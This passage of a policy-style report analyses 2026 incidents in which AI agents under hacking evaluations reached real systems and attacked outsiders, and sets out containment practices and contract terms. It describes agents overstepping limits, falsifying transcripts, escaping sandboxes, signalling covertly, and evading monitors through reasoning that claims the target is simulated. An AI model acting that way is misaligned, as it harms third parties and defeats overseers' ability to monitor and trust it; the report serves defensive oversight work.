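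| July | 141,006 runs of hacking evaluations | Unauthorised access to real systems | Three incidents, in six runs | Runs that Anthropic wrongly thought were offline |
| August | The transcripts that the July search had missed | The same | One incident, in one run | Any other gap in the list |
| Wide search, first stage | About 481 million transcripts | Signs of internet access, such as public network addresses | 9.2 million transcripts to review (1.9 per cent) | Connections that left no such sign |
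| Wide search, second stage | Those 9.2 million, with Claude as the reviewer | Incidents of similar or worse severity | The same four incidents | Attacks that Claude misjudged, and milder cases |

The wide search makes it less likely that Anthropic had another severe incident, though by less than its size suggests. A scan for public addresses could miss traffic that passes through an internal machine, as the messages between OpenAI's agents did. Finding four known incidents again is also only a small test of the search. A search that missed one incident in five would still find all four about 41 per cent of the time (0.8^4).

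### What a random sample would have caught

Six affected runs in 141,006 is about 4 in 100,000. If Anthropic had read a random 5 per cent of the transcripts, about 7,050, and its readers had recognised every attack on a real system, each affected run would still have had a 95 per cent chance of being left out of the sample. The chance of catching at least one of the six would have been 1 − 0.95^6, or about 26 per cent. For a 90 per cent chance, Anthropic would have had to read about 32 per cent, or 45,000 transcripts, some of them records of more than ten hours' work.

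A sample would have been even less likely to reveal the full extent of the problem. The malicious package and the scan of 9,000 targets each occurred in a single run, so a 5 per cent sample would have had a 5 per cent chance of including each one. The chance of catching all three July incidents was about 1 in 2,200. But catching one would have been enough to expose the open connection and prompt a full search.

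Reading a random sample of logs works much better for finding common faults than rare ones. On the benchmark where CAISI found cheating in at least 4.8 per cent of logs, a random sample of 100 would have had a 99 per cent chance of including a case of cheating.

Having a model read every transcript avoids the sampling problem but can produce many false alarms. If the model wrongly flagged one in 1,000 of Anthropic's 9.2 million transcripts, people would have had to check 9,200 false alarms to find seven real cases. Making the model less sensitive would reduce the false alarms but could cause it to miss real cases.

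Irregular puts its own rate at fewer than 1 in 10,000 advanced simulations. At that rate, a set the size of Anthropic's would have up to 14 affected runs, so the two figures are compatible. But they don't confirm each other, because Anthropic's total includes runs in other companies' environments and Irregular's rate covers several customers. Irregular also doesn't say how many incidents or simulations its rate is based on.

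### Why the monitoring failed

Irregular says that a hacking test produces too much data for people to read. Models also try many different and unexpected things, so a monitor has to know the design of each exercise to recognise an action that doesn't belong in it. Justin Elze of the security consultancy TrustedSec said this "seems like a problem you would have solved before offering your testing services", according to The Record's *Irregular faces criticism over ‘spin’ in AI hacking postmortem*.

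Irregular is right about the difficulty, but in tests that were meant to be offline, a simple network alarm would have avoided it. Irregular's argument is much stronger for tests like AISI's, where agents were allowed online and a monitor had to judge what they did there.

That judgement is harder when the monitor reads the model's explanation. Anthropic tested its newer monitors on the three July incidents. Its live monitors, which can block an action before it happens, caught the behaviour reliably. But a monitor that reviewed transcripts afterwards, including the written reasoning, missed the Mythos 5 incident because the model's reasoning led it to classify the environment as simulated. A monitor flagged 1 per cent of the model's actions when the reasoning was visible and about 50 per cent when it was removed, according to noze's *Anthropic corrects the diagnosis on its cyber incidents*.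 Reviewing each transcript both with and without the reasoning would be an easy precaution.

Transcripts can also be false. In its review of the Hugging Face attack, METR found that OpenAI's agents had worked out how to make the record show a different command from the one they ran. About 7 per cent of the transcripts METR evaluated contained such falsifications, all small. The agents were trying to fool an automated scorer, but a falsified command would also mislead an investigator. If logs were kept outside the agents' reach, investigators could compare them with the transcripts.

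### The revised account of Claude's behaviour

In July, Anthropic thought its incidents were closer to an operational failure than to an alignment failure, in which a model does not behave as its developer intends. Its reasons were that Claude had been falsely told in the prompt that it was offline, that Claude had written that the systems it reached were part of a simulation, and that the newest of the three models had stopped when it realised its target was real.

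Anthropic withdrew that view in September. It said it should not have drawn such strong conclusions about what Claude believed from what Claude said it believed. It now attributes the incidents partly to biased reasoning, in which a model interprets the evidence in whatever way lets it continue, and recklessness, in which it keeps pursuing its task even when this could do harm.

The evidence is strongest for Mythos 5. Anthropic showed separate copies of the model each piece of output it had received during its run, without the surrounding context. The copies judged 79 per cent of the pieces to come from real systems. During the run, the model had clearly treated only about 1 per cent as signs of the real internet. It could therefore recognise the evidence, but it rarely did so while pursuing the task.

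Anthropic also replayed the run from just before the model committed to publishing its malicious package. When researchers added signs that the internet was real, the model acknowledged that it might be in 88 per cent of replays, up from 11 per cent, but still went ahead in roughly 45 per cent, about as often as before. When they stated outright that the server was live on the public internet, the model did not upload the package by its original route, but in 22 per cent of replays it looked for a simulated way to do so.

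A reminder of the test's scope lost much of its effect within three turns. The model stopped at once in 90 per cent of replays when the reminder was the last thing it had read, but in only 40 per cent when the reminder came three turns earlier. This weakens but doesn't refute Anthropic's July suggestion that a clear statement of scope would probably have kept Claude offline. These reminders came after the model had started on its plan, and a rule at the start might have kept it from forming one.

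The internal research model may have stopped only by luck, though Anthropic had found its decision encouraging in July. In replays from the moment it recognised a real company, it backed off within ten actions only 5.5 per cent of the time. Opus 4.7's weakness was instead that it assumed the real company was part of the exercise and hardly ever questioned this.

Some of the behaviour also depended on the design of the test. The internal research model lost its target because the environment shut the machine down after 24 hours. When researchers replayed the test with a command for abandoning a broken task, the model gave up within four turns of losing the target every time. The early Opus 4.6 had accidentally disabled its own target in January and tried to leave the task eight times before it attacked an outsider's machine, according to SC Media's *Anthropic finds 4th real-world attack by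 Claude agent, details models’ ‘biased reasoning’*. A working command for abandoning the task might have prevented both attacks.

These experiments have limits. A model replayed from the middle of an attack may continue partly because the earlier steps are already in its context, and Anthropic relied on other models to classify many of the responses. Anthropic also used tools meant to interpret a model's internal activity. These gave some hints that Mythos 5 had doubts it did not write down, but Anthropic considers those results inconclusive.

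In later experiments, AISI gave Mythos 5 a summary of its attack on the GitHub project and repeatedly edited the summary to make clear that the target was a real person with no connection to the test. The model attacked as often as before, according to The Indian Express' *UK’s AI safety institute finds Mythos 5 kept targeting real people*. Kumari reports in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test* that Mythos 5 began the attack in 83 per cent of Anthropic's own replays of that incident, compared with 0 to 13 per cent for three other models. The models faced similar conditions, so most of that gap presumably comes from differences between the models. However, AISI found that other models also attempted such attacks in simulated tests.

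### Dividing the blame between environment and model

According to the July account, Claude would have behaved well if it had been told the truth. That would make Irregular responsible for leaving the connection open and Anthropic responsible for writing the prompt. The September account adds a fault that only Anthropic could fix, because it alone trains Claude. This conclusion is more credible because it goes against Anthropic's interest.

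Anthropic's experiments show that models differ in how they respond to signs that a target is real. This counts against Irregular's claim that the exercise with the coinciding name revealed nothing notable about any particular model's behaviour.

The open connection was still a fault, because a test environment has to contain even a model that behaves badly. In most of the incidents, the harm required both the open connection and the model's bad behavior, and either party could have prevented it. A developer that blames only one fault may leave the other uncorrected, and so release a reckless model or test the next one in an environment that is still open.

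Anthropic's testing before release had not revealed misalignment this severe. Anthropic has since added an exercise that cannot be solved within its scope. Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in about 80 per cent of attempts at it, compared with about 30 per cent for the newer Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1. The newer models did so only after stating that their surroundings were simulated, which was true in this case, so Anthropic is unsure how they would behave on the real internet.

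### What each organisation disclosed

An outsider can check some of the disclosures much better than others.

| Organisation | Numbers it gave | Supporting evidence it published | Outside review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Four incidents, seven runs | The Mythos 5 transcript and detailed experiments | METR |
| OpenAI, on Hugging Face | Systems and accounts that its agents entered | A technical report | METR and Redwood Research on the agents' behaviour; CrowdStrike on key findings |
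| AISI | 19 actions in 10 of 122 runs | A 35-page technical report | METR, planned |
| Irregular | Fewer than 1 in 10,000 simulations | None beyond its post | None mentioned in its post |

Anthropic released one transcript, which is especially useful because other researchers can test Anthropic's interpretation of the model's behaviour. It withheld the other transcripts to protect the victims. UK AISI named the models, counted their actions and reported when it detected them. It also notified GitHub before publishing and worked with GitHub to alert the users the model had contacted.

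OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face attack the day after discovering its own connection to it, but didn't publish its full report until five weeks later, on 26 August. The report still left some things out, according to Forlini (2026) in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*. In early September, Reuters revealed that OpenAI's agents had hijacked a German-language wiki and a number of other sites. OpenAI had chosen not to disclose this until then, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic reports fourth cybersecurity incident with early version of Claude*. Any count of such incidents based on companies' announcements is therefore a minimum.

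Irregular's post drew the sharpest criticism. "Nothing in the post is falsifiable by an outside reader," Alan Woodward, a computer scientist at the University of Surrey, told The Record. Irregular did not say how many incidents there were in total, when they happened, or who was responsible for the repairs. Woodward also objected that Irregular counted several attacks as one incident because they shared a cause. The victims were not Irregular's customers, so its assurance that it had no evidence of a breach at a customer was irrelevant.

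Without knowing when Irregular chose the name and when the domain was registered, readers cannot tell why Irregular failed to spot the real domain. If the domain already existed when Irregular chose the name, the first check failed. If somebody registered it later, only a repeated check could have caught it. Disclosing the two dates would not have identified the victim or any customer.

Irregular explained its approach by saying that it wanted to let its customers finish their own disclosures, that it considered the core problems already public, and that its audit was still under way. It also argued that companies should share evidence such as transcripts only under a framework they have set up in advance. These are fair reasons for withholding transcripts and customers' names and for publishing later than the developers, but they don't explain why Irregular could not say how many runs had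 gone wrong or how long the connection had been open.

The Record also criticised Irregular for not saying whether it had notified the affected outsiders. The criticism seems unfair, since Irregular wrote that it had ensured affected parties were notified, though it didn't say when.

### The outside investigations

The most complete outside investigation so far concerns the attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* says the company brought in the security firm CrowdStrike to validate key findings, and worked with METR and the nonprofit Redwood Research to assess the agents' behaviour.

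Two METR employees and a Redwood researcher spent six days at OpenAI's offices between late July and mid-August. They received more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had posted, and about 1,300 transcripts with the agents' unedited reasoning. The three researchers could not read all of this themselves, so they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable. METR took no payment, but it used free access to OpenAI's models that it valued at roughly $400,000.

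OpenAI originally planned a two-day visit, but it invited the researchers back twice after they questioned how it had assembled the data and pointed out gaps. The extra time allowed them to correct at least one mistake. On the third visit, they learned that "PHASEONE", a name on the message board, was an agent coordinating much of the work. They had thought it referred to a stage of the agents' project.

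OpenAI decided what the review would cover. The researchers could examine the agents' behaviour from 26 June to 13 July, but not the earlier incidents in training, the agents' later compromise of OpenAI's infrastructure, or OpenAI's own investigation and planned repairs. They also did not see OpenAI's report before publication. Their findings are therefore good evidence of what the agents did, but much weaker evidence of whether OpenAI managed its environment properly.

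OpenAI could also remove any non-public information except the general scope and terms of the review, and it limited direct quotations from the agents' reasoning to 30. METR says that, apart from cuts noted in the report, OpenAI removed nothing important to the report's conclusions. METR stands by its findings, but acknowledges that its wish to keep good relations with developers, and not to discourage them from inviting investigators, influenced some of its drafting and editing decisions.

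A reader who commented on the online version of the report, *Brief independent investigation of agents behavior reasoning*, blames OpenAI for the restrictions. The commenter wants investigators to have access and editorial independence like that of the NTSB, the US agency that investigates plane crashes, and suggests that legislators consider requiring companies to grant both after serious incidents. According to The Decoder, METR itself wants investigators to be able to run the models involved and analyse their training data to work out why the misbehaviour arose. The Hugging Face review only partly met that standard.

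METR's agreement with Anthropic appears broader. It covers all four incidents and gives METR access to transcripts from outside the period when the incidents occurred. Anthropic's employees may share confidential information with the investigators. The first term is eight weeks, which both sides can agree to extend, and Anthropic says it intends to give METR as much time as METR thinks it needs. METR could investigate where the biased reasoning came from, since Anthropic searched its training data and could not identify a single root cause.

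The eight weeks, counted from Anthropic's announcement on 9 September, ended in early November, but METR does not appear to have published its findings yet. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* points out that METR's 5 November report on the pace of Anthropic's research is a separate project. AISI also said in August that it intended to have METR review its incident, but the two were still working out the scope, and no results appear to be public.

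METR also searched its own evaluations, and on 31 August it reported that an initial scan had found no evidence of agents hacking third parties (METR, 2026). It promised a more detailed update. Anthropic's first search missed an incident, so METR's initial scan offers only limited reassurance.

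## New technical requirements for test environments, from August 2026

Anthropic, OpenAI and AISI began changing their test environments before the outside investigations had finished. On 31 August 2026, Anthropic published a set of practices for every organisation that tests its pre-release models with reduced cyber safeguards, and asked those organisations to commit to them. The practices apply in full to partners that run hacking evaluations with their own harnesses, sandboxes or agents, and Anthropic says it follows them too. They do not apply to customers who use released models with the safeguards on. Anthropic paused outside hacking evaluations of its unreleased models after the incidents and has since resumed them under these practices.

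### Anthropic's practices for outside evaluators

Anthropic's post explains the practices but mostly does not specify how a partner would prove it had followed them. The last column of this table suggests suitable evidence.

| Practice | Summer failure it addresses | Evidence that the evaluator did it |
|---|---|---|
| No internet access by default; the only outside connection goes to the model's API | Irregular's accidental connection and AISI's deliberate one | The network rules in force, and a traffic log with no other connections |
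| API keys kept outside the environment | In part, the login that OpenAI's test and training jobs shared | A search of the sandbox for keys |
| Verification before every evaluation | The open connection that nobody at Irregular noticed from January to July | Dated results of connection attempts made from inside the environment |
| A supervised attempt by the model to escape | The escape of OpenAI's models through a package proxy | Transcripts of the attempts, a list of flaws, and a repeat test after repairs |
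| Proof that the task is solvable | AISI's faulty prompts and the unreachable targets in Anthropic's cases | A reference solution that retrieves the flag from the version in use |
| Scope written as instructions | Anthropic's false statement that Claude had no internet access | The exact prompt, saved with each run |
| Real-time monitoring that can end a run | AISI's three-day delay and the months of silence at Irregular | A staged violation, with the time it took to stop the run |

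The network rule lets the sandbox reach only the model's API, so it cannot use a package proxy or a list of permitted sites, and the evaluator must install every tool beforehand. This restriction would have closed the routes that OpenAI's models and Kimi K3 took. In October, the US agencies CAISI (now CAISSI), the National Security Agency and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency issued looser, voluntary guidance that allows a strict list of permitted destinations behind a monitored gateway, according to The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices*.

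OpenAI's experience supports the stricter version. After the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI kept a few connections for metrics, logging and authentication. Its own red-teaming agents then found vulnerabilities in almost all of those services, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI resumes training AI, blocks internet access over security risks*.

A model that obtains an API key could start more copies of itself outside the harness, where no monitor would see them. No published account attributes a summer attack to such a key, but agents did use other credentials they found. According to OpenAI, GPT-5.6 Sol picked up a GitHub token during AISI's test that another developer's agent had left in public. An evaluator should therefore apply the rule to every credential. The Australian government's *Securing AI testing environments*, published in November, also recommends short-lived credentials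 that staff can revoke quickly.

For the escape attempt, the model under test looks for weaknesses in the sandbox's configuration and then tries to break out. It is instructed to stop and report if it succeeds. People supervise closely, the sandbox has no internet access, and ideally a second sandbox surrounds it. Even if 300 independent attempts all fail, the true escape rate could still be as high as 1 per cent (the 95 per cent upper limit is roughly 3 divided by the number of attempts). At that rate, an evaluation of 5,000 runs would contain about 50 escapes.

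Models probably escape more often when they are trying to than while doing another task, so the figure is pessimistic. But it helps explain why Anthropic wants partners to do this testing at length. Long tests will be hard to fit into Irregular's short turnaround unless developers hand over models earlier.

A task also has to stay solvable throughout the run. A check at the start would not have caught the timed shutdown that left Anthropic's internal research model without its target. The evaluator also needs to check the target during the run and give the model a command for abandoning a broken task. Anthropic's list includes neither of these measures.

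Some tests cannot meet the solvability rule. Irregular's *FrontierCyber* tests models on real devices, databases and networks with no planted vulnerabilities, so nobody can know beforehand that a way in exists. Anthropic also breaks the rule on purpose in the new pre-release exercise, which has no solution within its scope. In both kinds of test, the evaluator has to rely more on the other safeguards.

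Anthropic wants prompts to say "You should not access the internet" instead of "You do not have internet access". If somebody has left a connection open, the instruction still applies but the claim is false. But models can ignore instructions. According to OpenAI, AISI's prompt identified the networks in scope and named several systems as out of scope, though it set no rules for using the open internet. The Australian guidance warns against relying solely on prompts or on a model's built-in safeguards.

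Monitoring can help only if it is faster than the attack. OpenAI replayed the Hugging Face attack with its new monitors running. They alerted staff about 30 minutes after the agents escaped, more than 30 hours before the point when the break-in happened in the original attack (Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training*). In September, a model in training reached the internet through a DNS misconfiguration, a fault in the system that turns web names into addresses. The monitors flagged it within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later.

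Those times would have been short enough to protect Hugging Face, but might not have been short enough to contain Mythos 5's malicious package, which 15 systems downloaded in about an hour. Anthropic's practices require the monitor to end the run as well as alert someone. Its own internal version also blocks the suspicious action before it takes effect.

Anthropic does not say who should verify a partner's sandbox or whether the partner must send in the results. If Irregular only declares that an environment is sealed, Anthropic is in much the same position as before July. Anthropic would have better assurance if its contract let it inspect the test logs or repeat the connection test itself.

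### The changes at AISI, OpenAI and Irregular

AISI paused its highest-risk hacking evaluations after its incident and promised to make three changes before resuming them: tighter control of internet access, real-time monitoring and a review of how it designs tests. On 1 October it announced that it had made all three, with support from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, and could resume most of its testing (AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026)). It described these changes as the first phase of the work.

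AISI's approach to the network differs slightly from Anthropic's. AISI already used fine-grained network controls in its other evaluations and is now adding them to its cyber ranges, the simulated networks that agents attack. It hopes to limit what agents can reach while keeping the ranges realistic. It now also checks that tasks are correctly specified and that a model can solve them by the intended route. AISI says good containment should not depend on the model choosing to respect its boundaries, but its own summer test did not follow this principle.

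OpenAI promised on 4 August to review its approach to third-party testing "in the coming weeks". The review was to cover how the company identifies high-risk evaluations, agrees on their scope, and decides on requests for internet access or reduced safeguards. It would also set expectations for isolation, credentials, monitoring and stop conditions, and establish clearer procedures for reporting incidents. Four months later, OpenAI does not appear to have published the outcome or any resulting requirements for outside evaluators.

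Anthropic's list does not cover warning other developers or affected outsiders when a test goes wrong. The unpublished review would fill that gap. In July, Irregular's other customers had to wait for such a warning.

OpenAI has published much more about its own environments. It paused its most advanced training in late September, after an agent in a supposedly offline environment reached another company's chatbot, and resumed training on 1 October without internet access. OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* later described the new controls for both training and evaluation. Agents now work in an "offline world" of saved web pages, according to Engadget's *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training*.

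OpenAI's red-teaming agents still escaped from virtual machines and found a way to exchange signals through the timing of a processor's memory cache. OpenAI says it has fixed the virtual-machine flaws and now monitors for attempts to collaborate. These results are a strong reason to test a sandbox by attacking it before relying on it. But the controls protect OpenAI's own systems, so they would not have closed the connection at Irregular.

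Irregular disabled the affected exercise and reviewed its logs. It says it is expanding manual review of what models do and setting up an internal team to challenge its assumptions about containment. The most contested question is when a test should have internet access. Irregular left that to a white paper on best practices, which OpenAI said it would help with. The paper does not appear to have come out by early December.

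In the meantime, Irregular presumably follows Anthropic's practices when it tests Claude, but it has not published a general rule for its other customers. Because Irregular has reused exercises across developers, Anthropic's rules may also protect some other developers. Those developers cannot rely on this, because Irregular might run the same exercise with different network settings for each customer.

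### A pre-run checklist for an invented exercise

Suppose an evaluator plans 500 runs of an exercise called Alder, in which a model must take a flag from a fictional company's payroll database. The checklist below adapts Anthropic's practices and adds three items: Irregular's check on names, a search for all kinds of credentials, and the shutdown test that the Australian guidance recommends. The exercise and its figures are invented.

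| Item | Test | Result recorded | Condition that stops the run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network | From inside the sandbox, a script tries to reach 40 public addresses | None reached, 09:10 | Any connection except to the model's API |
| Credentials | A script searches files and settings; staff then plant a decoy key | No real credentials found | Any use of the decoy key |
| Company name | Staff search the web and domain records | Failed: somebody registered a matching domain nine days ago | A match with a real organisation or domain |
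| Sandbox | The model makes 300 supervised attempts to escape | One flaw found and repaired; no escapes in 300 new attempts | Any sign of an escape |
| Solvability | A script follows the intended route to the flag | Flag retrieved in 41 minutes | The target stops answering for five minutes |
| Scope | A second person compares the prompt with the environment | Three machines in scope, internet use forbidden, abandon command works | An action against any other system |
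| Monitor | Staff imitate a forbidden action against a machine they own | Run ended after 4 seconds; staff alerted after 50 | The monitor fails or goes offline |
| Shutdown | The duty officer isolates the whole environment | Isolated in 30 seconds | Nobody on duty can do this |

The exercise cannot start because the company's name now matches a real domain. The evaluator could rename the company and use a web address ending in ".test", which internet standards reserve so nobody can register it publicly. But that ending might reveal to the model that its surroundings are simulated, which the evaluator could avoid by registering an ordinary-looking domain itself. Either way, the new name changes the prompt and the simulated machines, so staff have to repeat the scope and solvability tests.

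The next day everything passes and the runs begin. Six hours into run 212, the payroll server crashes. Five minutes later, the harness ends the run and records it as invalid, not as a failure by the model.

The decoy key is a canary, a planted item that reveals when an agent has gone out of bounds. The US guidance suggests using canaries. It also says an evaluation should start or resume only if senior leaders are satisfied with the level of risk, so Alder's checklist needs a named person to approve it.

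The evaluator should save the completed checklist along with the version of the environment. If someone finds a faulty setting three months later, the evaluator can then work out which customers' runs it affected. A columnist for SC Media argues that every evaluation should leave a "receipt" of this kind.

The network test might have missed the flaw in OpenAI's package proxy, but the escape attempts would have been more likely to find it.

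### The dispute over realism

Irregular and AISI have both defended internet access in tests, arguing that a sealed test could understate what real attackers would achieve with the model. OpenAI made a related point in earlier guidance on evaluations, which warned that a harness without useful features can understate what a model can do (OpenAI).

Testing a model without the internet can understate its ability, but neither Irregular nor AISI said in August by how much. UK AISI has found, partly in work with Irregular, that models do better on hacking tasks when evaluators let them use more computing power. An evaluator worried about a low score could therefore raise the limit on computing power before allowing internet access. Raising that limit endangers nobody if the sandbox contains the model.

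Internet access can also make a model look more capable than it is. Kimi K3 downloaded the answer to its task, and CAISI found models looking up published solutions. An attacker facing a new target would have no solution to look up, so allowing this makes a test less realistic in the most important respect.

Agents can get much of what they need from the internet without a live connection. Evaluators can install tools beforehand, save documentation, and run their own servers to imitate outside services. OpenAI has concluded that live internet is unnecessary for training and for "most evaluation". Evaluators can also study attacks on outsiders offline. In September, UK AISI reported that in simulations, GPT-6 Astra carried out unsanctioned supply-chain attacks, which plant malicious code in software that others use, more often than earlier OpenAI models had.

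Saved pages go out of date, though, and nobody can predict everything a resourceful attacker might look for. A simulation may also change how the model behaves, and Anthropic has this doubt about its newer models' results. In April, UK AISI reported that an agent in one of its sandboxes had worked out which organisation was running it, despite measures to hide this.

Anthropic and AISI now allow internet access only case by case, but they use different criteria. AISI requires staff to justify the access. Anthropic works with the evaluator to determine whether they can reliably detect and stop a run that leaves its scope. A sensible rule would require both, because neither check alone shows that access is both necessary and safe.

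Anthropic adopted a stricter rule for its own tests, announcing on 9 October that it had cut live internet access from all internal evaluations. By then, it had reviewed old transcripts and found problems well outside hacking tests. According to The Tribune's *Anthropic restricts internet access in internal AI evaluations after Claude bypasses safeguards*, Claude Mythos Preview ran into an error in a university's online scientific tool and used a flaw in the tool to run commands on the server. Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted an online form despite instructions to stop before that step. One agent sent Philadelphia police a false murder report, which was caught as spam (UA.News' *Anthropic cuts off internet access for internal AI agent tests*).

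Some cases involved US government websites. Anthropic says they had minimal real-world effects and were much less severe than the summer's break-ins. Even so, they weaken the August practices' assumption that the main danger comes from hacking tests with reduced safeguards. *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (Southern, 2026) reports that some cases came from Anthropic's everyday internal use of Claude.

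Under the October decision, Anthropic dropped some public evaluations and moved others offline, which may make its results harder to compare with those of other developers. It plans to restore access once it can show that its safeguards and monitoring are reliable. Its new tools blocked every reported case in testing, but Anthropic already knew about those cases, so this is weak evidence of how the tools would handle a new trick. OpenAI has not said what improvements would justify restoring access for training.

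Reliable monitoring may also become harder. In December, AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reported that several properties that make it possible to monitor models are weakening. Verma (2026) argues in *Containing AI Agents Is Not the Same as Controlling Them* that developers locked down their environments quickly, but their ability to detect a loss of control has not improved as quickly. If that is right, exceptions for internet access should become rarer unless monitoring improves.

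### Measurements that could settle the trade-off

Evaluators could measure the loss of realism by giving the same model the same tasks in a fully sealed environment, with an offline copy of the web, and with live web access, counting only successes achieved without cheating. Detecting a rise in the success rate from 40 to 50 per cent would take about 390 independent runs in each condition (for a 5 per cent significance level and an 80 per cent chance of detection). If the model scored nearly as well with the offline copy as with live access, realism would be a much weaker argument for live access.

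The live runs would themselves put outsiders at risk, so evaluators could first keep the model offline and record its requests for outside material and services. If nearly all the requests were for tools and documentation, an offline library could supply them. Any requests for live services would show which services the evaluators need to simulate.

Evaluators would also have to measure how often models leave their scope and how many of those runs a monitor stops in time. Agents took unsanctioned actions in 10 of AISI's 122 runs. At that rate, agents would do so in about 82 of 1,000 runs, and a monitor that stopped 95 per cent of those 82 would miss about four. To miss fewer than one on average, it would have to stop almost 99 per cent. The test should use attacks that the monitor's designers have not seen, and it should count an alert as a success only if it comes before any harm.

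Even a large difference in scores matters only if it could change a decision. If a sealed test already shows that a model needs the strictest safeguards, a live test would add danger without changing the terms of release. Live access is easiest to justify when a sealed score falls just short of a threshold and the offline substitutes leave real doubt about whether the model belongs above it.

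## Contract terms for evaluators and infrastructure providers

The contracts behind the 2026 incidents are not public. ComplexDiscovery wrote in August that nobody outside the companies knew how they had divided responsibility, and none of them appears to have published its terms since. Outsiders cannot tell whether Irregular broke a promise to its customers when it left its environments online, or whether it had promised to warn them of such a fault. It is still possible to compare one developer's standard terms with the clauses that lawyers, a security columnist and Irregular have proposed since the incidents.

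### What a testing contract usually covers

A contract for a security test normally lists the targets, the excluded systems, the login details the tester may use and the conditions for stopping, according to the October column in SC Media. The tester has to report any real production data it finds, and the two sides agree which evidence to keep or destroy. Contracts for testing AI models may add clauses that protect the model. In May, before any of the incidents became public, Hurel and colleagues recommended clauses on intellectual property, destruction of data, expiry of access and notice of security breaches. They also wanted evaluators to tell the developer about any dangerous ability they find within a set number of hours.

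These terms work only if both sides understand the test environment correctly. A list of excluded systems does not help if neither side knows that the model can reach them, and a stop condition fails if nobody notices that the model has met it. Limits on credentials cover only those the evaluator provides, but several models found others during the summer. A duty to destroy test data can even do harm, because the transcripts may be the only evidence of an attack that nobody has noticed yet.

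Anthropic's published terms for individual consultants, the *Independent Contractor Agreement* (2026), require them to promptly report any unauthorised use or disclosure of Anthropic's confidential information, but no clause specifically requires them to report an open internet connection or an attack on an outsider. Companies that supply services to Anthropic have separate terms, the *Inbound Services Agreement*, and nothing public shows which terms Irregular signed. Irregular probably did not accept the consultant terms unchanged, since they forbid similar work for other frontier developers during the contract and for up to six months afterwards.

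### The run record, notification and the right to check past runs

The SC Media columnist proposes three new terms. They are one practitioner's proposal, not an industry standard.

Under the proposal, the evaluator would give the customer a dated record of every run. The record would identify the version of the harness or environment, the network access in force, the target systems, the model and its safeguards. It would also show whether several customers shared the environment and where the evaluator keeps the evidence. It would not have to include anything about the other customers.

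The evaluator would also have to notify a customer of any material fault in a configuration, harness or shared service that the customer's runs used, even if another customer's test revealed it. Most incident clauses apply only when something goes wrong in the customer's own test. The notice should list the affected runs and their dates, the control that failed, any traffic to outside networks, and the evidence the evaluator has yet to account for.

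Finally, the customer could require the evaluator to check whether its past runs used the faulty configuration and report the result. The columnist warns that this is difficult because logs expire, the people who ran the test may not maintain the harness, and nobody may have recorded which jobs used a changed setting. An evaluator that knows customers may ask for this check has a reason to keep better records from the start.

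Some law firms have made overlapping proposals. Lowenstein Sandler's *For the General Counsel* suggests choosing one important job an agent did and trying to reconstruct it from records alone. The records should show the agent's instructions, configuration and credentials, and whom or what it contacted. The firm also asks which records someone could have edited and which would still exist 90 days later. AISI's agent changed its earlier public posts to make them look harmless, so an evaluator should store run records where the model cannot write to them.

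Kohel's *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident* recommends notice within 24 to 48 hours of a containment failure. Kohel writes for companies that buy AI systems, but the deadline would suit a developer hiring an evaluator just as well. Mondaq's *When AI Becomes The Hacker* suggests contract terms on emergency shutdown and cooperation after an incident. The most distinctive part of the column is a right to have past runs checked, which neither Kohel nor Lowenstein Sandler proposes.

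A contract could also include two of the changes Irregular wants: a framework for sharing transcripts and clearer documentation of each exercise's setup.

Confidentiality terms could prevent an evaluator from warning other developers about a fault in a shared environment. Anthropic's consultant terms, for example, allow a consultant to use Anthropic's confidential information only to provide services to Anthropic. If Anthropic told a consultant about such a fault, the consultant might break the contract by using that information to warn another developer. A contract therefore needs an exception that lets the evaluator describe the fault without identifying the customer or model involved.

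The column also places the duty to warn only on the evaluator, although a customer may find the fault first. Anthropic took four days to warn Irregular in July, and a clause that bound only Irregular would not have shortened that delay. Customers should also have to report suspected faults in shared infrastructure, perhaps within 24 hours and before they have confirmed every detail.

### A fault from March, found in July

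In this invented example, developers A and B use the same evaluator. On 2 March, the evaluator's staff change a network rule and accidentally connect a shared environment to the internet. B has 2,500 runs there in mid-March and another 2,000 on 12 May. B releases its model in April, relying partly on the March results. On 10 July, A discovers that its model attacked a real company, and tells the evaluator that day. A publishes an account on 4 August. The evaluator keeps network logs for 90 days.

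| Terms in B's contract | What B learns | When |
|---|---|---|
| None of the three | The evaluator had a fault; B cannot tell whether it affected its own runs | 4 August, from A's account |
| Run record only | 4,500 of its runs had internet access | 4 August, or in March if somebody reads the records |
| Notification only | An environment it used was open, but not which runs used it | 12 July |
| Right to check only | As much as the evaluator can reconstruct by hand | Mid-September, because B does not know to ask until August |
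| All three | The 4,500 affected runs and their dates, then the results of a search for attacks | 12 July for the list; late July for the search |

The run record could have exposed the fault in March, but only if it listed the environment's actual network access. If staff copied "no internet" from the design document, the record would contain the same mistake. The evaluator should fill in the network access field from a connection test.

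Notification matters partly because network logs are kept for a limited time. The March logs are already gone by 10 July. The May logs last until 10 August, so a warning on 12 July gives B four weeks to save them, while waiting for A's public account would leave six days. Even with all three contract terms in place, B would have to rely on transcripts for the March runs. Keeping the logs longer would solve this more cheaply than any investigation.

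Even after learning that 4,500 runs were online, B would not know whether a model had attacked anyone. If attacks occurred in 1 in 10,000 runs, the upper end of the rate Irregular reported, the chance of at least one among B's runs would be about 36 per cent (1 − 0.9999^4,500). B would also have to look for runs in which the model succeeded by finding the answer online, since B relied on those scores in its release decision.

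OpenAI was in roughly B's position in July, when Irregular warned it two days after hearing from Anthropic. That was reasonably quick, and close to Kohel's deadline. But nobody has disclosed whether a contract required the warning, and a customer should not have to depend on an evaluator's goodwill to be warned.

### Warranties and audit rights

A warranty is a contractual promise that a statement is true, and the party that gives it may owe compensation if the statement is false. Kohel recommends that buyers get a warranty that evaluations take place in audited and strictly contained environments.

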